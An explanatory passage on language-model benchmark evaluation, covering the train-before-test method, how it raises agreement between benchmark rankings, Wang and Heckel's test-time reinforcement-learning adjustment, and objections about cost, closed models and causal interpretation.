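If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal practice would make them agree. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, and evaluated each model twice:

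- **Direct evaluation:** they tested the model as released, with no solved examples in the prompt.
- **Train-before-test:** they fine-tuned the model for up to five passes on the benchmark's own training split, then tested it on the test split. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save compute, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in each model.

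They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every pair of models and check whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

For example, if one benchmark ranks three models X, Y, Z and another ranks them Y, X, Z, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1.

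Average tau rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 under train-before-test, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 440 of those pairs in opposite orders before the training and about 220 after it.

GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematical word problems, but the tau between them was only 0.55 under direct evaluation. It rose to 0.84 after training. MathQA is multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a written answer, so the difference in format may have obscured the similarity.

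Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61. The researchers consider such examples weaker preparation than fine-tuning. By this measure, a few-shot prompt removes some of the effect of unequal practice but leaves most of it.

### One main factor, mostly size

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component of a principal component analysis gives each model a single number, chosen to account for as much of the variation in the table as possible. This component accounted for 70% of the variation in the direct scores. After equal training, it accounted for 86%, and for 93% among the Qwen models alone.

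The researchers interpret this number, which rises with pre-training compute, as a model's general potential. They suggest that the other factors visible in direct scores partly reflect different exposure to the benchmarks. But in a blog post about the work, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang calls the exact cause of these factors an open question.

Comparing a 70-million-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one makes agreement easy, because the larger model should win on almost everything. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

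| Parameters (billions) | Tau, direct evaluation | Tau, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helped in every group, but a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put only about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Someone choosing between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters therefore can't rely on one benchmark to predict how they rank on the others. The researchers expected agreement to drop among models of similar size, because size is the main thing that separates the models.

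The choice of benchmarks also limits how widely the result applies. Only 37 benchmarks in the researchers' test software had at least 1,000 training examples. The researchers dropped seven that required written answers, because they were expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with training, and one because its ranking contradicted nearly all the others. Most of the remaining 24 are multiple-choice tests. GSM8K is one of two that require a written answer, and none involves programming or long tasks for AI agents.

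Fine-tuning itself could have produced the agreement by making the models more alike. To test this, the researchers used text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. They ranked the base models by how well they predicted this text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average tau of 0.78, so the models were largely in the same order before fine-tuning, though this again partly reflects their size. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51.

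### Practising on the test questions

The result of train-before-test can depend on which training data the evaluator picks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A difference that large could easily change which of two models scores higher.

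Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no labelled data:

1. **One solved example.** The model repeatedly attempts a single problem with a known answer, and training rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the expected format.
2. **Majority voting on the test questions.** The model answers each test question 32 times without access to the correct answer. Training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer.

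If the baker problem were a test question and 20 of the 32 attempts gave 3 bags, training would make those 20 attempts more likely. If most attempts gave 5 bags, training would reinforce that wrong answer, so the method depends on the model already being right fairly often.

It also depends on the solved example. On a set of medical cases with four possible diagnoses, a small model trained only by majority voting learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. All its attempts then agreed, which earned the full reward, but its accuracy was only 25%.

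Changing the solved example in Wang and Heckel's method altered the MATH500 score by less than 1 point. The method looks far more stable than supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the fine-tuning data came from different sources, while the solved examples all came from the benchmark.

Training on test questions would normally count as contamination, even without the answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were nearly equal, so the models had learned little specific to the questions they were trained on. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, had similarly found no evidence that training on unlabelled test text inflated the scores of three models on 25 classification tasks.

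### The gap between base and reasoning models

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. These versions' published scores were 27.07 points higher on average. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared.

They conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task and don't reflect better reasoning. There are two reasons to be more cautious:

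- **The starting scores came from other papers.** In an experiment with Llama models, the fine-tuned version went from a published 50.0% on MATH500 to 46.3% in Wang and Heckel's own test, after extra training that should have helped it. Differences in testing may therefore account for part of the change. They can't account for most of it there, because the base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%.
- **The adjustment is itself a kind of reasoning training.** The base model practised solving mathematics problems and was rewarded for consistent answers. It may have become better at mathematics as well as more familiar with the format. The test on two halves of MATH500 can't distinguish these, because either would help with new questions from the same benchmark.

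It is safer to conclude that a base model can catch up with most of these versions after a modest amount of training on the task, which still makes the published gains less impressive.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception. They had been trained on solutions from a much stronger model, and they kept a consistent lead after the adjustment. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that practicing the task doesn't. The lead also shows that the method doesn't make all models equal.

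### Objections and replies

The most serious practical problem is that an evaluator can't fine-tune a model without its parameters or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reply that providers who don't allow fine-tuning are at fault, and that wider use of train-before-test would give them a reason to allow it. This may be fair, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare closed models now. None of the three studies that adjusted models in this way applied its method to a frontier model.

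Compute is a smaller obstacle for small models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 GPU hours on fine-tuning and 400 on testing, so the adjustment took about 26 times the compute of testing alone. Wang and Heckel compared the methods on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. In total, supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long as direct evaluation, and their own method took 6.6 times as long.

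Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt argue that evaluators can save money by using fewer benchmarks, because rankings on one benchmark now carry over to others. Their own results weaken this argument, since results on one benchmark poorly predict results on another among models of similar size.

Many newer benchmarks have no training split, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include one. Until then, evaluators can use data from a similar task, as with HellaSwag, or Wang and Heckel's method. But its majority voting doesn't suit programming, where many different programs can be correct and agreement between attempts is weak evidence that they work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also acknowledge that if a developer has trained on private task data, outsiders may have no comparable data for training the other models.

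There is also a question about cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute the newer models' lead mainly to training on the test task, which requires two assumptions:

- **Practice reaches a ceiling.** Otherwise, a model that had practised before would still be ahead after everyone received the same extra training. The researchers point out that older models did catch up, which suggests that the training was sufficient.
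- **Fine-tuning afterwards has much the same effect as similar data during pre-training.** Their evidence is that the fine-tuned older models were almost indistinguishable from newer ones by compute and accuracy.

Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on the same similarity in scores that the assumptions are meant to explain. Suppose newer models were better at arithmetic because their general data was cleaner. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems might still bring older models up to their level, and the lead would disappear even though earlier practice hadn't caused it. The cloze results make this explanation much less likely for MMLU, but there is no equivalent test for GSM8K.

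The GSM8K estimate is also less precise. In the researchers' causal analysis, the part of the lead that didn't come from training on the test task was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so the result is consistent with a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

Finally, many people use a model exactly as released and want to know how well it works in that state, so for them the benefits of earlier practice should count in the score. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt agree that direct evaluation is the right guide to immediate use, and offer train-before-test as a complement for people who plan to adapt a model. Their public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, accordingly ranks models by potential rather than out-of-the-box performance.

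### Why equal training doesn't recover a few-shot score

The adjustment adds exposure to every model until they have all had plenty, rather than removing the effect of exposure from the original scores. This moves all the models to the tuned end of the scale between few-shot transfer and benchmark-specific tuning.

Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | 88% | 70% |
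| After the same training | 90% | 90% |
| Few-shot score with no earlier exposure | unknown | unknown |

The middle row shows that the models do equally well when both are fully prepared, but not how well either would have done without preparation. Model A gained only 2 points, perhaps because it had already trained on the benchmark and would have scored 65% without that training. Or it may have had no exposure and been good at the task from the start. Meta's largest Llama 3 model also gained almost nothing from the GSM8K training split, so a small gain is weak evidence of earlier exposure.

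The same applies to GPT-4. Suppose OpenAI had fine-tuned the base model on the whole GSM8K training split and its score had risen from 92% to 94%. That would give a good estimate of *T*, the tuned score in the second section's formula. But *F*, the score of a clean model, would still be unknown, so GPT-4 could not be placed on the scale.

To compare how models perform on a task they weren't trained on, an evaluator needs either versions of the models trained without the benchmark data or a task that is new to all of them.
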